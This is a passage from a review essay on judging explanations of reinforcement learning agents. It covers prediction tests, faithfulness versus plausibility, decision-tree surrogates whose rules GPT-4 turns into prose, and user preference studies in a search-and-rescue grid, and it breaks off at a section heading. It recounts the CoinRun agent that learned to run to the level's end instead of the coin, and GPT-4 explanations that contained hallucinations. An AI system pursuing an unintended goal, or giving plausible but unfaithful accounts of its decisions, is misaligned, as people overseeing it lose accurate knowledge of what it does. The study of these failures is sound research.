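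People can also guess an action without help. The language model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment tended to assume that agents deal with rubble and victims immediately. When it was given explanations written without any information about the agent's behaviour, its predictions in ambiguous states were right 80% of the time for Rescue agents and 30% for Search agents. The model knew no more about Rescue agents than about Search agents, but Rescue agents happened to do what it expected.

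To catch such guessing, Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a condition with no explanation. Researchers can also choose states in which the obvious answer is often wrong, but even that may not be enough. Poché and colleagues made sure the classifier had mislabelled half of their texts, so someone who always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, language models that had seen neither explanations nor examples of the classifier's output still scored above 70%, so they were evidently guessing many of its mistakes as well.

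In a long task, a correct prediction may be weak evidence that someone understands what the agent is trying to achieve. In an ambiguous state, for example, users who expect Search and users who expect Rescue all predict the engineer's move correctly. Asking users to predict more steps helps to separate the two groups, but small errors then add up. Someone who predicts each step with 90% accuracy, independently of the others, has about a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

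### Prediction without insight, and insight without prediction

Critics can object that people may predict an agent by picking up a pattern, as with the engineer that walks up and down a column of rooms. Defenders of prediction tests can reply that the researcher chose states that were too easy. Someone who wrongly thinks this engineer is searching for rubble will expect it to go to new rubble in a neighbouring column. The engineer will walk past, and the wrong prediction will reveal the mistake. Madumal and colleagues' four new situations served a similar purpose.

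This reply is partly right, but no set of test states can rule out a pattern that happens to fit them all. Researchers are also limited in how unfamiliar they can make the states, because the explanation may not contain what an observer needs to predict behaviour in them. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a language model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and gives as its reason that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. A reliable pattern is also enough for some users. For example, a medic who only needs to keep out of the engineer's way can do so without knowing why it walks up and down.

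The other main objection is harder to answer by choosing better states. Some users need to contest or repair a decision, and predicting it doesn't help them. Suppose the medic has reported rubble in the next room, but the engineer keeps exploring. The coordinator may predict every step correctly and still want to know whether the engineer received the report, because that determines whether she should resend it or overrule the engineer. A programmer who wants to stop this from happening again needs to know which part of the system to change.

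Gyevnar and Towers say that explanations should help people decide when to contest an agent's decisions and trace its errors. If so, researchers should test whether people can do those things. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already proposed experiments in real applications that might measure whether an explanation helps people identify more errors. For people who work alongside agents, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how much the team achieves, how long it takes, and how often its members get in each other's way. They acknowledge that a team can do well without explanations, that time is a noisy measure, and that conflicts are hard to count. Researchers who use these measures still keep the central claim that an explanation should improve what people can do, and give up only the idea that prediction is always the right thing to measure.

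Gyevnar and Towers regard ratings and prediction tests as complementary, because ratings show which explanations people prefer and may be willing to use. *CausalXRL* (2026), a study of explanations for a strategy game, combined ratings with multiple-choice questions about what agents would do, but reported only eight answers per group to those questions. When researchers collect both, they can also see whether users' confidence matches their performance. Gyevnar and Towers warn that users who become confident in a wrong idea of the agent may end up worse off than people who never received an explanation.

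## The view that an explanation must match how the agent decides

A false explanation of an agent can give correct predictions for a long time if the situations that would expose it don't come up. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such a case with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. An onlooker would have said that the agent was going for the coin, and that explanation would have correctly predicted where it went in every training level. But when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

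On the third view of understanding, the quality of an explanation depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the process that produced the action. "It is going for the coin" was wrong by this standard even on the training levels, although users can follow it and it passes any prediction test that uses only those levels. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the program reached its prediction.

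Jacovi and Goldberg reject both users' judgements and users' performance as measures of faithfulness. To show the problem with performance, they imagine a program that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlighting doesn't show how the model reached its answers.

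### From a policy to a paragraph

The most direct way to get a faithful explanation would be to read it from the network itself, but specialists can do this only in part and for small networks. Zhang and colleagues instead train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the agent, and explain the agent's actions from that. Their surrogate is a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether room (2, 1) contains rubble or whether anyone has explored room (3, 0).

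The first step is to train the tree. From all the trees π̂ they could build, the researchers want the one that minimises

E[L(s, a, π̂)]

where a is the agent's action in state s, L is a penalty for a tree that chooses differently, and E is the average over states. They could simply record the agent and train the tree on the recordings, which is all that Zhang and colleagues describe in their first version of the method. The trouble is that one wrong move can take the tree to a state unlike any in the recordings, where it is more likely to go wrong again.

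The later versions therefore use an algorithm called DAgger. It lets the tree choose some of the moves, collects the resulting states, labels each with the action the agent would have taken, and trains a new tree on the enlarged data. It repeats these steps several times. DAgger requires somewhat more than observing the agent, because someone must be able to run the agent's policy in states the agent did not reach by itself.

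The second step is to find the rules for one action. A program starts at the first question in the tree and follows the answers that are true of the current state until it reaches an action. The questions and answers along the way are the decision path.

In the third step, a language model turns the path into prose. Its instructions describe the grid and what the rules represent, and include a warning that the agent may not be making the best decisions. They also include three sample explanations by a human expert, who did not know which strategy the agent was following.

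Suppose the engineer steps east from room (1, 0), where Search and Rescue produce the same move. Under Search, its path through the decision tree consists largely of questions about which rooms have been explored, while under Rescue the path contains questions about rubble. From a path with no questions about rubble, the language model can therefore infer that the engineer is ignoring the rubble in room (2, 1), and give exploration as the reason for the move. Zhang and colleagues write only that the agent "may" have reasoned with these rules, because the tree approximates the agent.

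### How closely the tree matches the agent

Researchers usually measure a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the agent. Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes of search and rescue from random starting positions and found the following agreement:

| Strategy | Engineer | Medic |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 83% | 88% |
| Rescue | 96% | 87% |
| Fixed | 100% | 100% |

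The 2025 paper adds two worlds where agreement was lower, at 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a small grid in which the agent has to reach a red ball among other objects.

Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement in search and rescue to the tree's lack of memory, since it uses only the current state. If an agent's move also depends on something it remembers from earlier moves, no decision path can include that factor, so the explanation will leave out part of the cause even when the tree chooses the right action.

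To avoid incorrect explanations, the system explains an action only when the tree and the policy agree on it, a rule already used in *Understanding Your Agent*. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves about one in six of the Search engineer's actions unexplained, and about one in four in BabyAI. These may well include the moves that puzzle people most. Agreement on a single action is also weak evidence of a shared reason. In room (1, 0), a tree that had wrongly learned Rescue would choose the same next move as a Search engineer, east, and the system would explain the move by the rubble.

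A single fidelity figure does not show how agreement varies between states. *ReasonX* (2026), on reasoning with decision trees, describes fidelity separately for each end point of the tree. A tree that matches the agent 83% of the time might match it almost always on one path and half the time on another, and a rescue coordinator would want to know which kind of path her explanation came from. Fidelity can also change with conditions. In *xSRL* (2024), a study of explanations for agents that must act safely, fidelity to one agent's actions fell to 42.8% when an adversary interfered with the agent.

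Even a test with users can measure their understanding of the surrogate instead of the agent. The 30 participants in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) received a decision tree and a Ms. Pac-Man state, and had to work out which action the tree would output. A high score would show that they could read the tree, but how much they knew about the original agent would depend on the tree's fidelity to it.

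### GPT-4 as writer and predictor

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, explain the moves of their hand-written agents under three conditions. It received the decision path, or examples of the agent's past states and actions, or no information about the agent's behaviour at all. It then predicted the agent's next action from its own explanation. A human expert scored the results, with 20 samples for each figure, half from the engineer and half from the medic. "Reason" in this table means the reason for the next action:

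| Agent and type of state | GPT-4 received | Strategy correct | Next action correct | Reason correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ambiguous | Decision path | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| | Sampled behaviour | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| | Neither | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | Decision path | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| | Sampled behaviour | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| | Neither | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Rescue, goal reached with the current move | Decision path | 100% | 40% | 75% |
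| | Sampled behaviour | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | Neither | 90% | 65% | 65% |
| Fixed | Decision path | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| | Sampled behaviour | 5% | 65% | 0% |
| | Neither | 0% | 35% | 0% |

The ambiguous Search states are the best evidence for the method. GPT-4 assumed that agents follow Rescue, and examples of a Search agent's behaviour did not correct this assumption. None of the 20 explanations based on sampled behaviour identified the strategy, compared with 18 of the 20 based on the decision path. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few samples.

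Some of the tree's advantage may come from its easier format. GPT-4 received the decision path as sentences about selected facts, but the sampled behaviour as rows of ones and zeros for all 20 rooms, because written-out states would have taken up too much space. Zhang and colleagues did not test sampled behaviour in sentences, which would have separated the effect of the format from that of the tree.

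The rest of the table shows that an accurate explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. For Rescue agents about to reach their goal, decision paths led to more accurate explanations than sampled behaviour but worse predictions, because a path covers only the current move.

The Fixed agents show the opposite, because GPT-4 made correct predictions about them without giving a single correct reason. It learned from examples of their behaviour that they moved north and south, and worked out that an agent in the top row could not go further north. The paper's text reports 60% correct actions and its table 65%, a difference of one prediction in 20. GPT-4 predicted 13 actions correctly from the examples and 8 from the decision path, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in identifying the strategy, 1 against 16, is much less likely to be due to chance.

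Even the decision-path explanations could get an important detail wrong and still allow accurate predictions. When a Search agent was several moves from its goal, only 25% of them named the right room, but GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 95% of cases. Presumably the named room often lay in the same direction as the real one. A coordinator could use such an explanation to anticipate the engineer's next step, but would usually go to the wrong room if they planned to meet it at its destination.

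The method has been tested less outside search and rescue. There, Zhang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, rank the explanations against a true account of each move. For Pacman, it ranked GPT-4's decision-path explanations as the most correct 32% of the time, and those written without any behaviour data 40% of the time. In BabyAI, decision paths came first for correctness even though the tree's fidelity was slightly lower than in Pacman, so low fidelity alone does not explain the Pacman result.

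### Turning the explanation back into rules

Zhang and colleagues' fidelity figures apply to the tree, but a reader sees only the prose, which can misrepresent the tree. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, check the text itself by converting it into rules and running them.

The researchers record about 10,000 steps of a trained agent and sort each measurement into levels such as low, medium and high. For each action, a program groups similar states and keeps the conditions shared by the common states in each group. A fixed template puts these conditions into words, so the answer to "When will you do this?" is a list of conditions joined by "and" and "or". A language model only interprets the user's question. The researchers also tried three language models for writing the text, but the models left out some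 information and presented the data incorrectly.

To check an explanation, Terra and colleagues turn each condition back into a rule for an action. The same condition can appear under several actions, so they give each rule a weight, such as how often the agent took that action when the condition held. If a state fits none of the conditions, they use the nearest condition. They then compare the actions the rules give with the agent's recorded actions, and use the rules to perform the task and measure the reward.

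In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, the rules matched about 73% of the agent's actions, but following them earned only about 17% of the highest reward. Since there are only two actions, guessing would match about half. Terra and colleagues explain that a few mistakes at critical moments can decide the outcome. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the best sets of rules matched 92% to 94% of actions and got the car to the top in some runs.

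Explanations that matched the agent's actions more often did not always earn a higher reward. In a simulation of mobile phone antennas, rules that matched 70% of the agent's actions earned an average reward of 5.44 on a scale up to 10, close to the agent's own 5.54. Rules that matched 80% earned 5.05, so a person would have run the network better by following the less faithful rules.

These tests catch failures that readers could easily miss. The text about CartPole may be clear and true of most moves, yet leave out the few conditions on which the agent's success depends. But the tests compare only what the rules and the agent do, so rules that reproduced every action might still not match how the agent decides.

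### The same behaviour from different workings

Using fidelity as evidence of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption behind many evaluations. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found agents for which it seems false. They trained 100 networks to imitate the same taxi driver program, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then used software to work out every situation each policy could reach, rather than watching sample runs, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

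The researchers then measured how strongly small changes in each input affected each network's output. The networks differed in which inputs mattered most. For example, some were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's east-west position, while for others it was the reverse. When they required five of the networks to complete seven jobs instead of five, one still always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one succeeded 18% of the time, and two never did.

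This is a serious problem for judging explanations by prediction alone, because no prediction test in the five-job world could have distinguished these networks. A surrogate tree trained only on their behaviour there would have been the same for all of them, and so would any explanation based on it.

A more faithful explanation would not necessarily have helped. Gross and colleagues did not show that the rankings of inputs could predict which network would fail, and they leave the connection between rankings and failures for future work. The rankings also look odd, because all 21 networks in their published list were most sensitive to an input called "done", apparently a marker for the end of a run. If so, it would have the same value whenever the taxi had a move to make, and could hardly explain why the taxi went north instead of south.

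One way to avoid the surrogate's errors is to test the policy directly. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) changes the state one small step at a time and runs the policy on each new version. It collects the connected states in which the action stays the same, and the smallest changes that lead to a different action. For a trained taxi agent that was about to pick up a passenger, the action stayed the same in only three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should, since a taxi can pick up a passenger only where the passenger is.

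These results are exact because the explanation comes directly from the policy rather than from an imitation of it. But the number of states to check grows quickly, and the method needs a state made up of meaningful facts, so the full search suits small worlds better than camera images. It also describes only what the choice depends on near one state, and doesn't show how the network computes that choice.

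*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) would class this kind of evidence as behavioural. It reserves "mechanistic" for faithfulness that researchers establish by intervening in the intermediate steps of a decision, as Taufeeque and colleagues did when they overwrote parts of the Sokoban network's plan. For most models, nobody can do this completely. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess faithfulness through indirect measures, which can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models.

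### How faithful is faithful enough?

Zhang and colleagues concede that their explanations are not guaranteed to describe how the agent actually decides. They reply that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, and that how faithful it must be depends on its purpose and audience. People explain the behaviour of colleagues and pets by attributing beliefs and wishes to them, and still plan around that behaviour successfully even though the attributions may be inaccurate.

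Jacovi and Goldberg would accept much of this. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because an explanation simplifies the model and must therefore be wrong about it somewhere. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to say for which tasks or inputs an explanation is faithful enough. The disagreement is over how to tell when an explanation is faithful enough.

The comparison with pets is less reassuring than it sounds, because a false belief about why an animal acts can hold up only until circumstances change. Suppose a cat comes to the kitchen at six because it hears the neighbour's car, but its owner believes it knows when dinner is. The owner's belief correctly predicts what the cat will do each day until the neighbour goes on holiday. By then the owner has at least watched the cat for years in many different circumstances, which few people will have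 done with a new robot.

A rough idea of an agent can also be worse than none. In the ambiguous Search states, GPT-4 assumed that any sensible agent would clear rubble first. People make similar assumptions about colleagues, and many participants in the 2023 study made this one too. In these states, GPT-4's explanations from sampled behaviour led to one correct prediction in 20, while the decision-path explanations led to 18. The decision-path explanations meet the standard that Zhang and colleagues set, at least for a language model predicting one move ahead.

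People who have to change an agent also need to know how it decides. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents became much better at going for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. A developer who believed the agent was already going for the coin would have had no reason to make this small change.

However, the researchers moved the coin and watched the agent, and learned without looking inside the network that the coin was not causing its behaviour. They needed further experiments to decide whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Trinh and Nguyen (2024) later reported, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, signs that such an agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Supporters of prediction tests can fairly claim CoinRun as a success for their method,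 although the method works here only if someone thinks of moving the coin.

This makes the case for faithfulness strongest where nobody can foresee the new situations or test them at an acceptable risk. It is weaker where mistakes do little harm and soon come to light. If the coordinator reads that the engineer is after the rubble in room (2, 1), she can discard the explanation as soon as she sees the engineer continue east from room (2, 0). But a judge who reads a false explanation of a defendant's risk score may never see anything that contradicts it.

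## What users can judge when shown the current state and the state after the next goal

Researchers can give study participants the same chance to catch a false explanation that the coordinator has when she watches the engineer. They show participants the agent's current state and action, one or more explanations, and a picture of a later state, ideally just after the agent achieved its next goal. Suppose the explanation is that the engineer is going east to clear the rubble in room (2, 1). The explanation passes this check if the later picture shows the engineer in that room with the rubble gone, and fails if it shows the engineer in room (3, 0) with the rubble still in place.

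Studies that show users both states still collect opinions, usually about which of two explanations is more helpful. But the states give users some evidence about the agent that doesn't come from the explanation. Users see what happened, so they don't have to predict anything.

### The two preference studies of 2023

In September 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported a study in which 32 people each saw ten states from the search-and-rescue grid, half with an action by the engineer and half with one by the medic. For each action, they chose the more helpful of two explanations, one that GPT-4 had written from the decision path and one that used a template to put the same rules into words mechanically. They also chose between GPT-4's explanation and one by a human expert, giving 320 choices for each comparison.

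The participants significantly preferred GPT-4's text to the template, but did not prefer the expert's text to GPT-4's. The researchers also counted which facts the explanations mentioned. GPT-4 and the expert tended to emphasise the same facts, while the templates often included unhelpful ones, such as rooms that an agent was not in.

The September paper mentions no later state, so people apparently judged the texts from only the current state, the action and the wording. This hardly matters for the comparison with the template, because both texts came from the same rules. People were mainly choosing the one that was easier to read, which they can judge without knowing what the agent did next.

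In November, Zhang and colleagues reported a second study that included pictures of "the current and future world states", so that participants could judge accuracy against what the agent actually did. Forty people answered 1,106 questions, about 28 each, and could rate two explanations as equally helpful. This time the researchers added explanations that GPT-4 wrote from examples of the agent's past states and actions.

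| Decision-path explanation compared with | September, 32 people | November, 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Template explanation | Decision path preferred | Decision path preferred |
| Explanation from sampled behaviour | Not compared | Decision path preferred |
| Expert's explanation | Expert not preferred | Expert not preferred |

The study found no preference for the expert, but one kind of text could still have an advantage too small or too inconsistent to detect. The binomial test also treats every choice as independent, although a participant who likes shorter texts could choose the same kind of text in most of their 28 answers. The 1,106 answers from 40 people therefore carry less information than 1,106 answers from different people would.

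The later state could have made the most difference in the new comparison, with explanations from sampled behaviour. Those explanations often gave the wrong strategy, and a picture of what the agent did next could expose the error. But the November paper doesn't break the preferences down by strategy, and the September study had no such comparison, so nobody can tell how much the later state affected users' preferences.

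### Hallucinations in plain sight

A hallucination is false information that a language model presents as fact, and in these studies the term also covers faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found hallucinations in at most 15% of GPT-4's explanations based on the decision path, whatever the agent's strategy and the type of state. In the user study, about half of the explanations based on sampled behaviour contained hallucinations.

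Participants preferred the decision-path explanation by a similar margin whether or not the competing explanation contained a hallucination, and the difference was not significant. If they had used the later state to check the explanations, their preference should have been stronger when the competitor contained a hallucination. The study could not distinguish whether they missed the errors or noticed them and didn't mind.

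The study could have missed a modest effect. If the three comparisons were about equally common, each half of this comparison contained roughly 180 choices, and a difference of up to about ten percentage points between the halves could easily have been due to chance. Readers also couldn't have caught some hallucinations from the later picture. To catch an invented victim in a distant room, for example, they had to compare the explanation with the current state. Even so, the result suggests that people who can check an explanation don't necessarily do so.

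### Questions after the explanation

In both 2023 papers, a smaller group could also question GPT-4 about its explanation in a chat window. Five people gave 20 responses in September and ten gave 40 in November, each after up to five minutes of conversation. They then said whether the chat had helped them understand the agent or the first explanation had been enough.

Whether people found the chat useful depended mainly on whether the agent did what they expected. Many assumed that it would deal with rubble and victims at once. They generally had no use for the chat when the agent followed Rescue, but found it helpful when the agent followed Search. They asked for clarification and shorter answers, and asked what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

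In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 explains that the medic is moving east to get closer to an unexplored room. The user asks why the medic didn't consider the victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 replies that either the observation missed the victim or the medic didn't take the victim into account, which could be a flaw in its decision-making. The second possibility is correct for a medic on Search, and it is useful to know because it applies to more than this one move. But the researchers asked people only whether the chat was helpful, not what they had learned from it, and the sample was small, with 60 responses from 15 people.

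### How far ahead was the future state?

The November paper doesn't specify which future state participants saw. It could have been the state one move later, the state after the agent's next goal, or several states in a row. The paper elsewhere describes identifying an agent's goal from its future actions, which would fit showing participants the state after the next goal, but that passage is about how the researchers themselves scored explanations.

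The same group's 2025 study gives a clearer idea of the interface. Participants who compared explanations watched animations that continued beyond the action in question. In one tutorial example, the explanation was that the medic was going west to rescue a victim in room (1, 4), but the animation showed the medic walking past the victim. An animation reveals more than a single later picture, and the researchers may have changed the display after 2023, so the 2025 study can't show what participants saw in the earlier one.

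This gap matters because a picture from one move too early can be worthless.

### An ambiguous move in numbers

Take the engineer's step east from room (1, 0), with rubble in (2, 1) and nobody yet in (3, 0). Suppose that a rater considers Search and Rescue equally likely beforehand. After seeing something the engineer did, the rater should believe that it is on Rescue with probability

P(Rescue | seen) = ½ P(seen | Rescue) / [½ P(seen | Rescue) + ½ P(seen | Search)]

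Here P(seen | Rescue) is the probability of that observation if the engineer is following Rescue, and P(seen | Search) is the same for Search. Both strategies lead to the step east, so both probabilities are 1. The formula gives ½ ÷ (½ + ½) = ½, which leaves the rater as uncertain as before.

| What the rater has seen | Probability under Search | Probability under Rescue | Resulting belief in Rescue |
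|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer in (2, 0), one move later | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Engineer in (2, 1), rubble cleared | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer in (3, 0), rubble still in (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A picture from one move later leaves the odds where they were, while a picture from after the next goal settles them.

A program that knows nothing about the engineer could write two explanations for every ambiguous move, one about rubble and one about unexplored rooms. Raters who see only the current state couldn't tell which is right and would choose correctly half the time. If they also saw the state after the next goal, they could choose correctly every time.

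The program did not contribute to the raters' perfect score. The later picture showed them which text was true, and neither text contained any information about which strategy the engineer was following. A coordinator who received one of these texts at random and acted on it before the engineer's next move would send help to the wrong room half of the time.

### Why show the later state at all?

Without the later state, raters cannot judge whether an explanation is accurate when several reasons fit the move. They will rely on what they expect a sensible agent to do. Suppose the engineer is on Search, but 80% of raters assume it is on Rescue. Without the later state, those 80% will choose the false explanation about rubble, and the other 20% will choose the true one about exploration. Once they see the engineer in room (3, 0) with the rubble still in place, all of them have the evidence to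 choose correctly.

When preference studies don't show a later state, participants favour explanations that match their assumptions. Accurate explanations of unusual agents therefore score worse, even though these are the agents people most need explained. For this reason, the researchers' 2025 instructions told participants to look for wrong reasoning only when the animation showed what the agent did afterwards, and otherwise to look only for incorrect facts.

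Seeing the later state also lets raters reject an explanation even if they find it clear and convincing. People in the Frogger study had little chance to do this.

Users who see the current state and the state after the next goal can judge only whether an explanation is consistent with that one outcome, and false explanations are sometimes consistent with it too.

### Outcomes that fit several strategies

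The state after the next goal is decisive when there are only two strategies to choose from, but it may not be when there are three. Suppose the engineer could also be on the Fixed strategy, which follows a set route east along the top row, and a rater considers the three strategies equally likely. If the later picture shows the engineer in room (3, 0), that rules out Rescue but leaves Search and Fixed at one half each. The explanation that the engineer is "exploring rooms nobody has visited" fits the picture, but it is false if the engineer is on Fixed, because the engineer would have walked into room (3, 0) even if the medic had just been there.

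The Search and Rescue strategies can also lead to the same next goal. Once the agents have explored every room, an engineer clears rubble under either strategy. The later picture then shows the rubble gone in both cases, so the probability of each strategy stays at one half.

A single pair of states does not show how the agent would behave elsewhere. More pairs help expose a false explanation only if they include states where it predicts a different outcome from the one the agent reaches. Suppose an explanation implies a rule that fits the agent's behaviour in 80% of states. One randomly chosen pair has a 20% chance of exposing the mistake, five independently chosen pairs have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵), and ten have an 89% chance. If researchers draw all the pairs from situations where the rule holds, as in CoinRun's training levels, the chance is zero.

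### Knowing the answer already

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it. This hindsight bias could easily affect raters who can see the outcome when they read an explanation, although neither of the 2023 studies measured it.

Vague explanations would benefit most from showing raters the later state. Given "The engineer is going east because it is needed there," a rater may take "needed" to refer to rubble if the later picture shows cleared rubble, or to exploration if it shows the engineer in a newly explored room. No outcome to the east could count against this explanation, and it would not help anyone predict beforehand whether the engineer will go to room (2, 1) or room (3, 0). A more specific explanation will look bad whenever the agent does something other than what it describes.

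A misleading explanation can give people wrong expectations when they have to predict an agent's behaviour before seeing it. *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) describes a system that reuses an expert's instructions to describe what an agent is about to do. In one test episode, the agent's rocket fell in a straight line and then curved widely to the right, and the explanation helped people understand its future behaviour. In another, the rocket drifted slightly to the left, but the system's descriptions clustered around the centre, and people wrongly thought the rocket was falling straight down. If they had been shown the end of the flight, they could have seen the mistake at once, and the researchers would have learned that people rejected the explanation but not that it could mislead them.

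### The key, the door and the exit

Some researchers use future states as the explanation. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that is asked to wash a shirt and takes it out of the washing machine. If the owner asks why, "Because the shirt was in the washing machine" is a poor answer. A better answer would refer to the next step, such as soaking the shirt before washing it so that the dirt comes out more easily.

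They define an explanation as the smallest set E of steps that would let a person understand how the agent gets from its current state to its target:

minimise |E| subject to P(Reach(s_target) | E) > α

Here |E| is the number of steps in the explanation, s_target is the target state, and α is the level of comprehension the person needs. Since nobody has a clear way to measure that probability, the researchers look for steps the agent can hardly avoid. They simulate the agent taking some random actions from a given state and then following its policy again. The more often it passes through the same state on its way to the target, the more important that state is. The only door scores high, while an open stretch of floor scores low because there are many ways around it.

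The researchers tried this in a small grid where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach an exit. The method selected three points on a route of about 20 steps: taking the key, passing through the door and reaching the exit. To check this selection, the researchers gave an untrained agent extra rewards for the key and the door. It learned the route in fewer attempts than agents given extra rewards at two other points. Agents rewarded at either the key or the door and at one other point did about as well as the first agent.

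Sakai and colleagues then tested the explanations on 60 people, who knew that the agent needed the key and the door but not where they were. The pictures showed only the nine squares in front of the agent. In the first experiment, each person saw the agent's starting position in three grids, each with a different kind of explanation: every step of the route, only the selected sub-goals, or randomly chosen steps. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether they could predict the route, whether the explanation was succinct, and how good it was overall.

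People rated the sub-goals higher than the random steps on all three questions, and found them more succinct than the full route. They rated their ability to predict the route from the sub-goals at 3.38 on average. Overall ratings correlated strongly with this rating (0.74) and hardly at all with succinctness (0.08). Succinctness did seem to matter once people felt that they could predict the route. In that group, those who found the explanation succinct gave it 4.07 overall, compared with 3.23 from those who didn't. Among the rest, succinctness made no significant difference.

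The question about predicting the route asked people for a rating, and nobody had to draw the route or choose it from a list. People had also just seen pictures of where the agent would go. Someone who had seen every step could truthfully give a 5 without working anything out. People shown the key and the door might feel that the route between them was obvious and still get it wrong. The researchers knew the correct route, so they could have asked people for it and scored their answers.

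A second experiment concerned the reason for the agent's next action. People watched what the agent had done so far, read what it was about to do, and saw either all the remaining key points or only the first. Ratings for understanding the reason averaged above 4 for both versions, and only the ratings for succinctness differed significantly. Opinions varied more about the version with only the first key point (a variance of 1.45, against 0.93). Some people only wanted to know that the agent needed the key, while others also wanted to know what it would do afterwards. A rescue coordinator might want either, depending on whether she was planning the engineer's next minute or the whole search.

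### Futures that the agent imagines

The states in Sakai and colleagues' explanations come from the agent's own simulation of its world, which had learned the small grid well. In a larger world, the simulation can differ from what really happens. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (Wenninghoff, 2024) outlines a doctoral project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that explains actions with this kind of simulated future. When a user asks about an action, the agent's learned model of the world predicts the next state, its policy selects an action for that state, and the process repeats until the model predicts that the agent has reached its goal. The user sees the resulting series of pictures.

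Wenninghoff had built a prototype but had not yet run the planned user studies. The imagined pictures are small (64 by 64 pixels) and blurred. If the agent walks in a circle in the imagined world, the place it returns to may have changed, which is a serious handicap in a maze.

An imagined future is a forecast that the user gets before the events, while the later picture in a state pair shows the actual outcome. If the engineer's imagined future shows it clearing the rubble in room (2, 1), and it then walks on to (3, 0), the forecast was wrong. Users could compare the imagined future with the actual outcome and might find that the agent misjudged the effects of its actions, which a picture of the outcome alone would not show.

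### Predict first, then look

Researchers can keep the benefits of the later state without giving away the answer if they show it in two steps. First, participants see the current state, the action and the explanation, choose the agent's next goal from a list, and say how confident they are. Then they see the state after that goal, rate the explanation and mark anything in it that they now think is false. Suppose that researchers did this for the step east by an engineer on Search, and obtained these invented results:

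| The explanation | Predicted the next goal correctly | Rated it helpful after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Names the unexplored room (3, 0) | 90% | 85% |
| "It is needed there" | 50% | 75% |
| Names the rubble in (2, 1) | 10% | 20% |

A study that used only state pairs would report the last column. It would correctly rank the false explanation lowest, but the vague one would seem almost as good as the specific one. The middle column shows that people given the vague explanation were guessing between two rooms. Comparing the columns also shows the effect of hindsight, since many people who couldn't predict the outcome from the explanation found it helpful once they knew the outcome.

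The November 2023 study already had most of the necessary material. The 2025 study included both prediction and preference questions, but about separate cases. Researchers already know the next goals of hand-written strategies, so for these they would mainly need more of participants' time.

A person who has just made a wrong prediction may blame the explanation and rate it lower. Researchers can measure this effect by having a second group rate the same explanations without predicting first. People also learn from the reveals. After seeing an engineer walk past rubble three times, they will expect it to do so again, whatever the next explanation contains. Researchers can switch the agent's strategy between cases and warn participants that they are doing so. Alternatively, they can end with new states that come without explanations, to test whether people can now anticipate the agent on their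 own. This test needs a comparison group that has seen the same state pairs without explanations, because people may work out the strategy just by watching.

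## Whether the explanations users favour are the ones that help them predict

If people preferred the explanations that helped them most, researchers could ask which explanation people liked instead of running prediction tests. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues measured both prediction and preference in the same 29 people, mostly college students. Participants answered 21 questions about eight cases from the search-and-rescue grid. They predicted the agent's next move in four cases and compared pairs of explanations in the other four.

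In the prediction task, participants watched an animation of the agent's moves so far, without knowing its strategy, and predicted what it would do next. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed wrong, and predicted again. The explanation came from the decision path, sampled behaviour, a template or a human expert. In the comparison task, participants saw two explanations in random order and an animation that continued beyond the action in question. They marked errors in both explanations and rated on a five-point scale which was more helpful.

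### How much the predictions improved

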